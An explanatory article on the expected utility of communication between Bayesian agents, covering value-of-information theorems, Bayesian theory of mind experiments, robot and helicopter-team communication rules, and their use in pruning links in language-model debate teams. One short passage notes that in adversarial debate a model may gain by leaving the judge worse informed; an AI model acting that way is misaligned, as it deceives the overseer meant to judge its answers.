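# The expected utility of communication between Bayesian agents, and its use in teams of language models

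## What does an agent gain by hearing what another agent thinks?

The expected utility of communication (EUC) is the benefit an agent can expect from a message about what another agent knows or believes. The concept comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, which treats a message as evidence that is valuable to the extent that it leads to better choices. Engineers who build teams of language models have recently adopted it because they need to decide which models should read one another's answers.

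In the simplest case, two agents each answer the same question without seeing the other's work. The question has two possible answers, one of them right. One agent, the receiver, may then read the answer of the other, the source, and change its own. Should the receiver read the source's answer?

The receiver believes that its own answer is right with probability c and that the source's answer is right with probability q. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and here a right final answer counts 1 and a wrong one 0. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With these utilities, the expected utility of giving an answer is the probability that it is right, so a receiver that reads nothing has an expected utility of c. When evidence comes in, the receiver updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which says that the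 new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Two quantities measure what the receiver gains from reading a signal. The value of information, the subject of Ronald Howard's 1966 article *Information Value Theory*, is calculated before the signal arrives. It is the expected utility of deciding after the signal minus the expected utility of deciding without it. The gain on dissent is calculated after the receiver learns that the source disagrees. It is the expected utility of the best answer minus that of the old answer, both under the receiver's updated beliefs.

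### A worked case

Let c = 0.7 and q = 0.8, and let the errors be independent, so that whether the receiver is right has no bearing on whether the source is. Four things can happen, with these probabilities:

| | Source right | Source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver right | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Receiver wrong | 0.24 | 0.06 |

With only two options, the agents disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, which has probability 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38. When they disagree, the receiver's answer is right with probability 0.14/0.38 = 0.368 and the source's with probability 0.632. The receiver should therefore switch in these cases, which raises its probability of being right by 0.263.

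The agents agree the remaining 62% of the time. Their shared answer is then right with probability 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90, so the receiver is much more confident, but it gains nothing because it gives the same answer it would have given anyway. The value of information is therefore 0.38 × 0.263 = 0.10. A receiver that switches whenever the source disagrees always gives the source's answer, so its accuracy rises from its own 70% to the source's 80%, which confirms the gain of 0.10.

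Hearing dissent does the receiver no harm, even though it then holds an answer with a 0.632 chance of being right, down from the 0.7 it started with. The 0.7 was an average over the cases where the source would agree (0.90) and the cases where it would disagree (0.368). The receiver now knows that it is in the second kind of case, where its old answer has a 0.368 chance of being right whether or not it hears from the source.

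The general result takes one more line. On dissent, switching turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability q(1 − c) and a right one into a wrong one with probability c(1 − q). The difference between these is q − c. So, when c and q both exceed one half, the value of hearing the source is max(0, q − c), and the gain on dissent is that figure divided by the probability of dissent, c + q − 2cq. The proviso about one half ensures that agreement never gives a reason to change. (A source that is right only 20% of the time on two-option questions is as useful as one that is right 80% of the time, provided the receiver knows this and does the opposite.)

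It follows that a source no more reliable than the receiver is worth nothing here. This result depends on the receiver having so few options, because the extra confidence that comes with agreement, or the doubt that comes with dissent, has value only if it can change what the receiver does. Suppose both agents are right with probability 0.7 and the receiver has a third choice, to decline the question for a sure utility of 0.6. Without a message, it answers, for an expected utility of 0.7. With a message, it answers if the source agrees and declines if the source disagrees, since each answer then has probability 0.5. Disagreement has probability 0.42, and declining is then better than answering by 0.1, so the message is worth 0.042.

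Adding more answer options changes little. Let the question have m options, and let each agent, when wrong, be equally likely to choose any of the wrong ones. Suppose the receiver has said A and the source B. Leaving out a common factor, Bayes' rule gives A a weight of c(1 − q), B a weight of q(1 − c), and every other option a weight of (1 − c)(1 − q)/(m − 1). B still beats A when q > c, and no third option can win as long as both agents do better than blind guessing. With four options and the same accuracies of 0.7 and 0.8, the probability of dissent rises slightly to 0.42, and both agents are wrong in about 10% of those cases. The gain on dissent falls to 0.238, while the value beforehand stays at 0.10. If one wrong answer is especially tempting, the wrong answers are no longer equally likely, and the weights depend on which answer each agent gave as well as how often each agent is right.

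### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

The value of the message was never below zero in these cases. This follows from a theorem whose best-known proof is in I. J. Good's three-page note of 1967, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back through Leonard Savage's work of 1954 to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

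The proof compares two orders of doing the same sum. For each action a and each possible signal y, let g(a, y) be the part of a's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the signal would be y. An agent that decides without the signal picks one action for all cases, and gets

max over a of [ sum over y of g(a, y) ].

An agent that waits can pick a different action for each signal, and expects

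sum over y of [ max over a of g(a, y) ].

The expected utility of the agent that waits for the signal cannot be lower than that of the agent that acts without it, because the waiting agent could always pick the same action. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes Savage on this point: "the person is free to ignore the observation". The waiting agent's expected utility is strictly higher unless one action is best whatever the signal turns out to be. A source with q below c therefore adds nothing in the two-option case, because keeping the old answer is best whichever option the source favors.

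The source need not be reliable for this to hold. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow use the example of a bettor who may listen to a free tip before staking a dollar on a horse at even odds. The bettor needs only some opinion about the tipster. If the tipster forecasts a win half the time, and the bettor would put the horse's chances at 0.7 after a favourable forecast and 0.4 after an unfavourable one, then betting blind is worth 10 cents on average and listening first is worth 20. But the guarantee covers only expectations, and Ahmed and Salow point out that the tip may still mislead. In the worked case above, the receiver abandons a right answer 14% of the time, but listening is still worthwhile because the receiver corrects a wrong answer 24% of the time.

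The theorem assumes more than that the information is free, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, states many of its other assumptions. Getting the information must not change the thing it is about. In Skyrms's example, from an old film comedy, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. The agent must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action by its updated beliefs. Someone who knows that he will draw the wrong conclusion from a message, or draw the right one and act against it, may have good reason not to hear it. This second condition matters most for two agents, because max(0, q − c) assumes that the receiver switches exactly when it should.

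Good's theorem also depends on the choice of decision theory. Good worked with Savage's version, where the agent's action has no bearing on which state of the world obtains. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an action partly by what choosing it would reveal about the world. Skyrms describes an evidential agent that would turn down a free look inside a box because of what its own later choice would indicate about the contents.

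Ahmed and Salow question a less obvious assumption, that the agent can tell which signal it has received. In one example, an agent glances at a clock with one hand, no markings and sixty possible positions. The glance narrows the position down to the true one and its two neighbours. For 60 cents the agent can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the position is an odd number, or the same bet on even. Before looking, each bet is worth 50 cents, so the agent rightly buys neither. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of the three are even, so the agent buys the bet on even and loses. The same happens at every position, and the agent can foresee it. This happens because the glance does not reveal which positions it has ruled out. An agent that knew it had been left with exactly 52 to 54 could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow grant that philosophers dispute whether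 perception works like this. For messages, "free information cannot hurt" applies to information whose content the receiver can identify and whose reliability it allows for.

Wheeler adds that the principle can fail for agents whose beliefs are ranges of probability rather than single numbers. It can also fail in games, where other players react to what an agent has learned. The theorem is therefore stated for a single decision-maker, and it applies to the two agents here only because they have the same goal.

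### Better and worse sources

Good's theorem compares having some information with having none. The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for every decision anyone might face. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he treated a source as an experiment, and called one experiment more informative than a second if a statistician can attain with the first every pattern of expected losses attainable with the second. He proved that this holds whenever one could reproduce the second experiment from the first by adding noise, without knowing the truth. He proved the converse there only for questions with two hypotheses, and proved the general case in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

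Enough noise makes a signal as uninformative as silence, so Good's result is the extreme case. On a two-option question, a source that is right 70% of the time is equivalent to one that is right 80% of the time with one answer in six flipped at random, so no agent should prefer it if consulting either takes the same resources. Similarly, an answer with its supporting argument contains the bare answer, so an ideal receiver never does worse on average with both than with the answer alone.

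Stated confidence is a good example. Suppose the source that is right 80% of the time is right on 95% of one half of the questions and 65% of the other half, and knows which half each question is in. A receiver with c = 0.7 that hears only the answer gains 0.10, as before. If it also hears how sure the source is, it switches only when the source is 95% sure. It then gains 0.25 on half the questions, or 0.125 on average. The additional 0.025 comes from not following the source on the questions where it is only 65% sure.

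### What a message costs

Reading a real message takes resources. If their value is k, in units where a right answer is worth 1, the receiver should read the message when q − c > k. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to language-model agents that can question a human user before acting. The agent estimates the value of each possible question, subtracts a penalty for the user's time, and asks the best question only if the result is positive. Higher stakes raise the utility of a right answer. In the paper's tests, a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess in an animal-guessing game, so the same improvement in accuracy justifies a penalty ten times as large.

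Whether a message is worth its cost, k, depends on what the decider already knows. Suppose k is 0.15 in the worked case. A coordinator that has not compared the two answers should not send the message, because its expected gain is only 0.10. If the coordinator has compared them and seen that they differ, it should send the message, because the expected gain is then 0.263. When comparing answers takes almost no resources, the best policy is to compare first and send only if they differ, which gives an expected net gain of about 0.04 per question.

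In teams of language models, the computation needed for communication adds up quickly. If each of N agents reads every other, there are N(N − 1) links, or 20 for a team of five. In *CONCAT*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, through two rounds of multi-agent debate, in which models exchange answers and revise them to reach a better joint answer. The debates used about 3.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per benchmark on average, compared with 280,000 for a single model answering alone.

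In AI research, "debate" can also mean adversarial debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge. Each is rewarded for winning, so a debater may benefit from leaving the judge worse informed. The result max(0, q − c) is about multi-agent debate, where the agents share an aim.

Ma and colleagues wanted to drop the least useful links, so they scored each one with a formula they derive from a Bayesian "Expected Utility of Communication" framework. They cite Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) for the framework. That article, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, presents a psychological model of how people infer what an actor believes, wants and perceives. Ma and colleagues also cite it for having the receiver use the source's confidence as its estimate of whether the source is right. They describe this step as first-order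 theory of mind, which means attributing a belief to someone else.

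## What did Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum model?

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, cognitive scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, call their mathematical account of theory of mind Bayesian theory of mind (BToM). It covers desires and perceptions as well as beliefs. BToM starts from a model of how a rational person would act, given certain beliefs and desires. An observer uses this model in reverse to work out from a person's movements what that person probably believes and wants.

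In the 2017 article, Baker and colleagues introduce BToM with the example of a student who leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and either may be empty. From his door the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

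People who watch an animation of this path conclude that the student likes Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he set out expecting to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. So they attribute to him a false belief and a desire for something that is not in the scene. An observer who simply assumed that people want whatever they walk towards could not reach these conclusions.

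### How the actor sees, believes and plans

BToM represents the person under observation, the actor, as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a standard model in artificial intelligence of an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything that matters. It consists of:

- a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
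- a reward for each action in each state;
- a set of possible observations, and the probability of each one in each state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives observations that may leave it uncertain of the true state. The agent therefore acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

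In the food-truck case, the state consists of the student's location, which he knows, and the arrangement of the trucks, which he may not know. He can take a step, stay where he is or eat. He observes whatever is in his line of sight in any direction, and updates his belief by Bayes' rule. If y is a possible arrangement of the trucks, x his location and o his observation, then

new belief in y ∝ P(o | x, y) × old belief in y,

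where ∝ means "is proportional to". Seeing the Korean truck in the near spot leaves three possibilities for the far one: the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. Looking around the corner settles which of these is true.

The student then plans how to get the most reward for the least effort. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, an earlier conference paper on the same scenario, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) gave each truck a reward between −20 and 100 and subtracted 1 for every action. Suppose that the student's reward is 50 for Korean food and 100 for Mexican food, and that going around the building adds 20 steps wherever he ends up eating. Let p be his probability that the Mexican truck is in the far spot. Looking increases his reward from food by 50 if the truck is there, and otherwise he goes back to the Korean truck. Looking is therefore worthwhile when 50p > 20, which means p >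 0.4.

This is the same as comparing the value of a message to its cost k, with a walk in place of the message. The student looks whenever a plan that begins with looking has the highest expected reward, so he does not need a separate desire for information. Baker and colleagues also give the example of a wall with a window. If the window is closer than the end of the wall, BToM will in some cases predict that the student goes to the window first, even though he cannot climb through it.

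People do not always choose the best action, so BToM uses a softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action).

The number β controls how reliably the actor chooses the best option. At β = 0, he acts at random. At β = 1, the value that fitted best in the 2011 study, an actor with two options chooses the better one 73% of the time if it is better by 1 unit, and 99% of the time if it is better by 5.

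### How the observer works backwards

The observer sees the actor's movements and wants to know the beliefs and desires behind them. Consider a single step, in which the actor looks, updates his belief and acts. Let B₀ be his belief before looking, P what he perceives, B₁ his belief afterwards, D his desires, S the situation (where he and the trucks are) and A his action. Bayes' rule then gives

Pr(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S).

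The left-hand side is the posterior, the observer's probability for each combination of beliefs, desires, perceptions and situation after seeing the action. The factors on the right are easiest to read from the end:

- Pr(B₀, D, S) is the prior, the observer's probability for each combination of initial belief, desires and situation before the actor moves. Baker and colleagues spread it roughly evenly over a grid of possible beliefs and desires.
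- Pr(P | S) is the probability that the actor sees P in situation S, which depends on his line of sight.
- Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) describes how he revises his belief after seeing P.
- Pr(A | B₁, D) is the probability that he chooses action A, given his revised belief and his desires. The softmax rule supplies it.

The full model repeats this calculation at every step of the path.

A simplified version of the food-truck story can be worked out by counting. Suppose the student never makes mistakes, ignores the effort of walking and starts out sure of what is in the far spot. He can rank the three trucks in six ways and can expect the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing in that spot, which makes 18 combinations. If the observer considers them equally likely, the probability that Mexican food is the student's favorite is 1/3.

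When he walks past the Korean truck, he must be expecting a truck that he likes better. Six combinations remain, and Mexican food is the favorite in three of them, so its probability rises to 1/2. When he sees the Lebanese truck and turns back, he must prefer Korean food to Lebanese. Only one combination remains, in which he ranks Mexican first, Korean second and Lebanese third, and he expected the Mexican truck.

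The real model gives graded answers because the actor can be unsure and can choose badly. Different combinations of belief and desire can also explain the same action. If Korean food is worth 50, a 20-step detour makes sense for a student who values Mexican food at 100 and thinks there is a 50% chance that the truck is there. It also makes sense for a student who values Mexican food at 75 but is 90% sure the truck is there. A 30-step detour would not be worthwhile for either student, so an observer who saw one would infer a stronger desire, a stronger belief or both. In the 2011 study, people's ratings changed with the length of the walk in the direction the model predicted.

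### How well BToM matches people's judgments

For that study, Baker and colleagues recruited 17 people at MIT and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. The other 16 watched 78 short animations that differed in the starting point, the path, the shape of the building and the number of trucks present. After each one, they rated how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting out, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

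Animations that stopped partway confused many participants, so the analysis covered only the 54 in which the student reached a truck and ate. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Baker and colleagues point out that movement reveals desires more directly than beliefs. If someone reaches for a glass, we can tell that she wants a drink, but not what she thinks is in the glass.

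Experiment 1 of the 2017 article also had 16 participants and 78 scenarios. The description of the participants matches the earlier one, including the numbers of men and women and the exclusion of one man, so this is probably a new analysis of the same data and adds little independent confirmation. This time Baker and colleagues kept the animations that stopped partway. They excluded five scenarios in which the path made no sense no matter what the student believed or wanted, leaving 73. They repeatedly fitted the model to some scenarios and tested it on the others, which guards against a model that fits only the data used to tune it. The correlations were 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs.

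The figure for desires comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. People's desire ratings hardly varied within a type, and after controlling for type, the model's predictions had almost no correlation with them (0.07). Belief ratings varied more within types, and the corresponding correlation was a modest 0.28.

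In Experiment 2, Baker and colleagues asked people to use an actor's behavior to learn about the world. The researchers recruited 200 participants online and analyzed the answers of 176, because a server error lost the rest. The actor was a man looking for lunch among three food carts. He liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian. The Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. The man could see a cart only when it was in his line of sight, and the participants could not see the carts. They watched his path in each of 19 scenarios and rated the probability of all six possible arrangements of the carts.

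In one scenario, the man sees the north spot, walks on until he can see the west spot, then returns north and eats there. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghani cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east, and the model produced the same result. The reasoning is that the man found his second choice first and went looking for his favorite. He must have found it closed in the west, because he would have eaten there if it had been open, and gone on to check the east if it hadn't been there. Across all the scenarios, BToM's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with participants' average ratings.

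Baker and colleagues compared BToM with three simpler models. In TrueBelief, the actor always knows where everything is. In NoCost, walking takes no effort. The motion-cue model leaves out mental states altogether and predicts people's ratings from the direction in which the actor moves, with weights fitted to the ratings themselves. These are the correlations with people's judgments:

| Model | Desires (Experiment 1) | Beliefs (Experiment 1) | Cart locations (Experiment 2) |
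|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief and NoCost almost completely fail to predict people's judgments about the actor's beliefs. TrueBelief cannot attribute a false belief to the actor because it assumes that he knows everything. NoCost ignores effort, so it cannot infer anything from his willingness to make a detour.

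The motion-cue model, however, matches people's belief ratings as well as BToM does. Baker and colleagues reply that its predictions fall into two clusters with little variation inside either, while people's ratings are more graded. The motion-cue model also fit the desire ratings worst of all the models, and it needed a new set of 48 weights for Experiment 2, where it still did much worse than BToM. The belief ratings in Experiment 1 alone therefore do not show that people reason about mental states as BToM describes. The better argument for BToM is that one set of principles accounts for all three kinds of judgment.

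In the group's earlier research on goals, too, simple cues worked well when someone headed straight for a goal, but a model of planning was needed when the path was less direct. Baker's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012), includes experiments in which people watched a dot move through a maze and judged which of three marked places it was heading for. A rule that used only the dot's latest step had a correlation of 0.96 with their ratings, compared with 0.97 for the best planning model. In a later experiment, people saw a dot make detours and then predicted its future route. A model that allowed for intermediate goals had a correlation of 0.96 with their predictions, compared with 0.54 for the latest-step rule.

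### Who originated the expected utility of communication?

Experiment 2 is the closest the 2017 article comes to communication, because participants learned where the carts were by watching a man who could see them, but his only goal was to get lunch. The main text describes one observer and one actor. The observer models the actor, but the actor has no model of the observer and so has no reason to tell the observer anything. Neither sends a message, and the text has no formula for the benefit of sending one.

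Baker and colleagues describe this arrangement as a special case of a framework for agents that model one another, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi published in 2005. They leave it to future research to extend BToM to several interacting agents with beliefs about one another's beliefs. They also leave open whether BToM could handle the complicated beliefs that people express in language. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) built on BToM to model how people interpret sentences such as "Alice believes it might rain" given what Alice does.

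The group's earlier work does not contain a theory of communication either. The 2011 paper ends by proposing that future models divide an actor's path into a sequence of goals, such as finding out what is behind the building and then going back for lunch. The thesis chapter on mazes is based on a 2009 article by the same three researchers, *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. The actors in its models know their whole environment, so nobody could usefully tell them anything about it. The chapter mentions that more general versions of its planning models can represent "a range of cooperative or communicative activities". It cites another researcher for this but does not develop such a model.

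The thesis also has a chapter on two agents that approach or avoid each other, based on work with Noah Goodman and Tenenbaum. The more sophisticated agents represent each other's goals. An agent trying to escape, for example, can use its beliefs about its pursuer's goal to predict where the pursuer will go and plan a route accordingly. But both agents know the whole layout of the maze, and they cannot send messages. In a survey of earlier research, Baker attributes the idea of planning what to say to change a listener's beliefs to a different tradition, and cites a 1979 article by Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault.

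Ma and colleagues therefore credit the wrong source for their framework. Their appendix defines the expected utility of communication as E[U | s] − E[U], where U is the receiver's utility and s is the source's signal. That kind of comparison comes from the decision theory of Howard and Good, which predates the 2017 article by half a century.

The article also only partly supports equating the source's confidence with its chance of being right. In BToM, an observer can attribute a belief to another agent, but whether that belief is true is a separate question. The student who walked around the building may have been very confident of finding the Mexican truck, but he was wrong. To learn about the world from someone's belief, a BToM observer has to consider what that person could see.

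BToM assigns a probability to each combination of beliefs and desires that another agent might have, and a theory of communication could use these probabilities as an input. Suppose an observer can see that the far spot holds the Lebanese truck, and could call out to the student before he sets off. Having watched him on other days, the observer assigns a probability of 0.7 to his having beliefs and desires that would send him around the building. If he would believe the message and go straight to the Korean truck, calling out would save him 0.7 × 20 = 14 steps on average. BToM could supply the 0.7, but the calculation also needs a model of how the student would respond to the message, and the observer needs some reason to care how far he walks.

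## How does a speaker work out whether telling is worthwhile?

Unlike a receiver, which judges a message before knowing its content, a speaker already knows what it could say and has to predict what the receiver will do on hearing it. The observer in the food-truck story can see what is behind the building, but she has to estimate where the student will go if she keeps quiet and where he will go if she calls out.

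Write w for the state of the world and r for the receiver's beliefs and desires. A receiver with a given r will take some action a₀ if it hears nothing, and perhaps a different action a₁ if it hears the message. The worth of telling is

sum over w and r of P(w, r) × [ U(a₁, w, r) − U(a₀, w, r) ] − k,

where P is the speaker's probability for each combination, U is the utility that the speaker assigns to the result, and k is the cost of speaking. In words, the speaker takes the expected utility, by its own beliefs, of what the receiver will do after the message. It subtracts the expected utility of what the receiver would do without the message, and then the cost of speaking. A speaker that only wants to help uses the receiver's utility as U.

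The receiver's beliefs determine a₀. Telling the receiver something it already knows, or something that would not change its plans, lowers utility by k. The receiver's likely reaction determines a₁, and depends on whether the receiver hears, understands and trusts the message. The speaker then uses its own knowledge of the world to judge which of the two actions is better.

### Calling out to the student

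This example uses the food-truck story with new numbers. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, and Korean food is worth 6 to him. He may be in the mood for Mexican food, which would then be worth 10. Going behind the building to look for the Mexican truck lowers his utility by 2, and coming back to the Korean truck lowers it by 2 more. He thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the Mexican truck is there. If he wants Mexican food, looking is worth 0.8 × (10 − 2) + 0.2 × (6 − 4) = 6.8, and eating Korean food straight away is worth 6, so he will look.

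The observer can see from an upstairs window that the Mexican truck is not there. If the student wants Mexican food, he will walk around the building and back, and end up with 6 − 4 = 2. If she tells him, he will stay and get 6, so telling him saves 4. If he does not want Mexican food, he will not go to look, so telling him saves nothing.

She does not know what he wants. If she starts with a probability of 0.5 that he wants Mexican food, calling out is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. Now suppose that he sets off past the Korean truck. A student who wants Mexican food does this straight away with probability 0.9 (otherwise he checks his phone first), and a student who does not want it does so with probability 0.1 (he may have a letter to post). By Bayes' rule, the probability that he wants Mexican food rises to 0.9, and calling out is now worth 3.6. If opening the window and shouting costs 3, she should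 speak only after that step:

| | Probability that he wants Mexican food | Saving from calling out | After a speaking cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before he moves | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| After he passes the Korean truck | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.6 |

The step taught her nothing about the trucks. It taught her about the student, which is the kind of inference that BToM describes.

Waiting can be better even when speaking at once would be worthwhile. Suppose that calling out uses up only 1 unit of utility, so that doing it immediately is worth 2 − 1 = 1. If she waits, there is an even chance that he passes the Korean truck, and calling out is then worth 2.6. If he does not pass it, the probability that he wants Mexican food drops to 0.1, so calling out would save only 0.4 and she keeps quiet. Waiting is therefore worth 1.3 on average, and it remains better as long as the delay wastes less than about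 0.67 of the 4 units he could save.

All this assumes that the student believes her. He will go to look unless his probability that the Mexican truck is there falls below 2/3, so her message has to lower it from 0.8 to below that. Suppose he is sure that she would say "it isn't there" if the truck were absent, but thinks she might also say so by mistake when it is there. The message changes his decision only if he puts the chance of that mistake below one half. If he puts it higher, he goes to look anyway, and her shout takes effort but achieves nothing, however good her eyesight is.

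The student would put a much lower value on the same information, because he has to average over what she might have seen, while she knows what she saw. Before setting out, he sees a 0.2 chance that a report from the window would raise his utility by 4 and a 0.8 chance that it would change nothing, so its expected value to him is 0.8. If asking and telling each lowered utility by 3, he would be right not to ask, and she would be right to tell him once she had seen him pass the Korean truck.

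### Robots that choose what to say

*Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 2001) defines the "expected utility of a communicative act" as the payoff that the speaker expects from its best action after sending a message, minus the payoff that it expects from its best action without sending it. The speaker works out both figures from a model of the receiver, which can include the receiver's model of the speaker, and so on. Both the name and the idea are close to CONCAT's, and the paper appeared sixteen years before the article that CONCAT credits.

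In the main example, two robots gather information. Each robot's utility is the total value of what the pair observes, minus a penalty for its own travel. The speaker stands near a low observation point worth 2. The other robot stands near a high point worth 4, but the speaker thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that the other robot can see that point through the trees. The travel penalty is 1 for going to the nearer point and 2 for going to the farther one.

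If the other robot does not know about the high point, it will stay where it is, because the effort of reaching the low point would cancel out the value of the observation there. If the speaker stays silent, its best plan is to go to the high point itself, for a net value of 4 − 2 = 2. If it tells the other robot about the high point, that robot will go there and the speaker can take the low one, for a net value of 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. The message is therefore worth 5 − 2 = 3. Part of that gain comes from the speaker's own change of plan, which the food-truck observer did not have to consider.

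Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee also consider a message that gets through only with probability p. Its worth falls to 3.6p − 0.6. When p is below 1/6, the message is worth nothing, because the speaker would do better to ignore its own message and go to the high point itself.

They then replace the trees with a single tree, so that the speaker is 99% sure that the other robot can see the high point. Telling it would improve the expected payoff by only 0.04, so if sending the message reduces the payoff by 0.1, the speaker should stay silent. If the other robot then announces that it cannot see through the tree, the speaker's expected payoff from silence drops from 4.96 to 2, and telling becomes worth 3 − 0.1 = 2.9. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee conclude that among self-interested agents, a question works best as a declaration of ignorance. The declaration changes the speaker's estimate of what silence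 would lead to, so getting an answer doesn't depend on courtesy. The student's first step past the Korean truck also revealed his ignorance, though he said nothing.

To test whether people choose the message with the highest calculated value, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee gave 32 graduate students four scenarios in which two batteries defend a territory against two missiles. In each scenario, the students could send one of five messages or stay silent. In the first three, 75%, 69% and 84% of them picked the message with the highest value. In the fourth, no message was worth sending, yet the students slightly preferred sending a useless message to staying silent. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee suggest that people may talk partly to maintain a social bond.

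A larger simulation tested whether the messages helped. Two batteries, each with three interceptors, defended against seven missiles, and one battery could send one message before each salvo. When both batteries were fully working and run by computer programs, the average damage was 717 without communication and 652 with it. For pairs of human players, it fell from 800 to 710. The calculated values of the messages did not always match the benefit of particular exchanges. In one episode the values of the three messages added up to 92, and communication reduced the damage by 91.8. In another, where most of the missiles headed for the same battery, the values added up to 247 and the damage fell by 356.

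A simpler rule came from Milind Tambe's work on teams of simulated helicopter pilots. Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, describes a system called STEAM, in which pilots commit themselves to joint plans and must tell one another when a plan has succeeded, failed or become pointless. Early versions of the team had shown what happens otherwise. In one run, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. But reporting everything would have flooded the radio, so a STEAM pilot reports a fact only if

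τ * C_mt > Cc.

Here τ is the probability that the team does not already know the fact, C_mt is the penalty for the resulting failure of coordination, and Cc is the cost of communicating. In good visibility, pilots do not report that they have passed a landmark, because the others have probably seen it and the penalty if they have not is low. They do report enemy tanks, which the others have probably also seen, because the penalty if they have not is high. The observer's decision to call out has the same form, with 0.9 × 4 on the left and 3 on the right.

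A pilot may also be unsure whether the tanks are a reason to abandon the plan. Tambe writes δ for the probability that they are, and Cn for the nuisance of a false alarm. The pilot then announces that the plan is off only if δ * τ * C_mt exceeds Cc + (1 − δ)Cn. When δ is low, a message that reports only a possible threat may be better, since it causes no false alarm.

In the tests, a team that followed the rule completed its missions. A team that reported everything also completed them but sent ten to twenty times as many messages, and the simulation could not run in real time with more than six helicopters. A third team, which spoke only when the penalty was high, got stuck on the way to its first battle position because it withheld a message that the others very probably needed but whose penalty was only medium. This third team succeeded in a different mission, escorting troop transports,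 with one or two messages, fewer than the team that followed the rule, and failed only after Tambe made the transports late. The rule was therefore safer, but it did not minimize the number of messages.

STEAM's designers supply its penalties, and the system represents the quantities only as low, medium or high. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee object that such figures are hard to obtain when the environment keeps changing or a teammate is hard to predict. Their own method calculates the value of a message from a model of the receiver, which the speaker must have.

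### When is the right moment to speak?

These methods are called myopic because the speaker decides as if this were its only chance to communicate and no one else would. Communication has also been built into decentralized planning, in which several agents share a goal but each sees only its own part of the world. *Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* (Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein, 2000) has each agent decide at every step whether to give up some reward to learn the others' situations. *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication* (Becker, Carlin and colleagues, 2009) later examined how the myopic assumption affects such decisions.

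The value of communication is how much the expected value of the team's plan rises if the agents communicate now rather than stay silent, minus the cost of communicating. This definition comes from Howard's value of information. Earlier myopic approaches include Tambe's rule and Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's method.

Becker and colleagues explain the first error with a story about Alice and Bob. Alice drives to the shop for ingredients while Bob starts cooking. Under myopic reasoning, Bob should keep phoning to check whether her car has broken down or the shop has run out. He doesn't need to, because he knows she would have called if either had happened, so her silence is evidence that all is well.

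For example, suppose the first agent collects an item of type A or B, with equal probability. The second agent plans to collect an A, and the team earns a bonus of 10 if the items match. If the first agent finds a B, it knows that telling the second agent is worth 10 minus the cost. The second agent doesn't know what the first has found, so it values getting in touch at 5 minus the cost. When the cost is below 5, the second agent always calls, and half of those calls are unnecessary.

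Raising the cost of communication can leave a team of myopic agents better off. The team's reward is 12 if the items match. At a cost of 4.5 per exchange, the agents communicate every time and net 12 − 4.5 = 7.5. At a cost of 5, the second agent stops calling, the first speaks only when it has found a B, and the team nets 12 − 2.5 = 9.5 on average. Becker and colleagues remove the error by choosing both agents' policies together, so that each takes account of when the other would speak.

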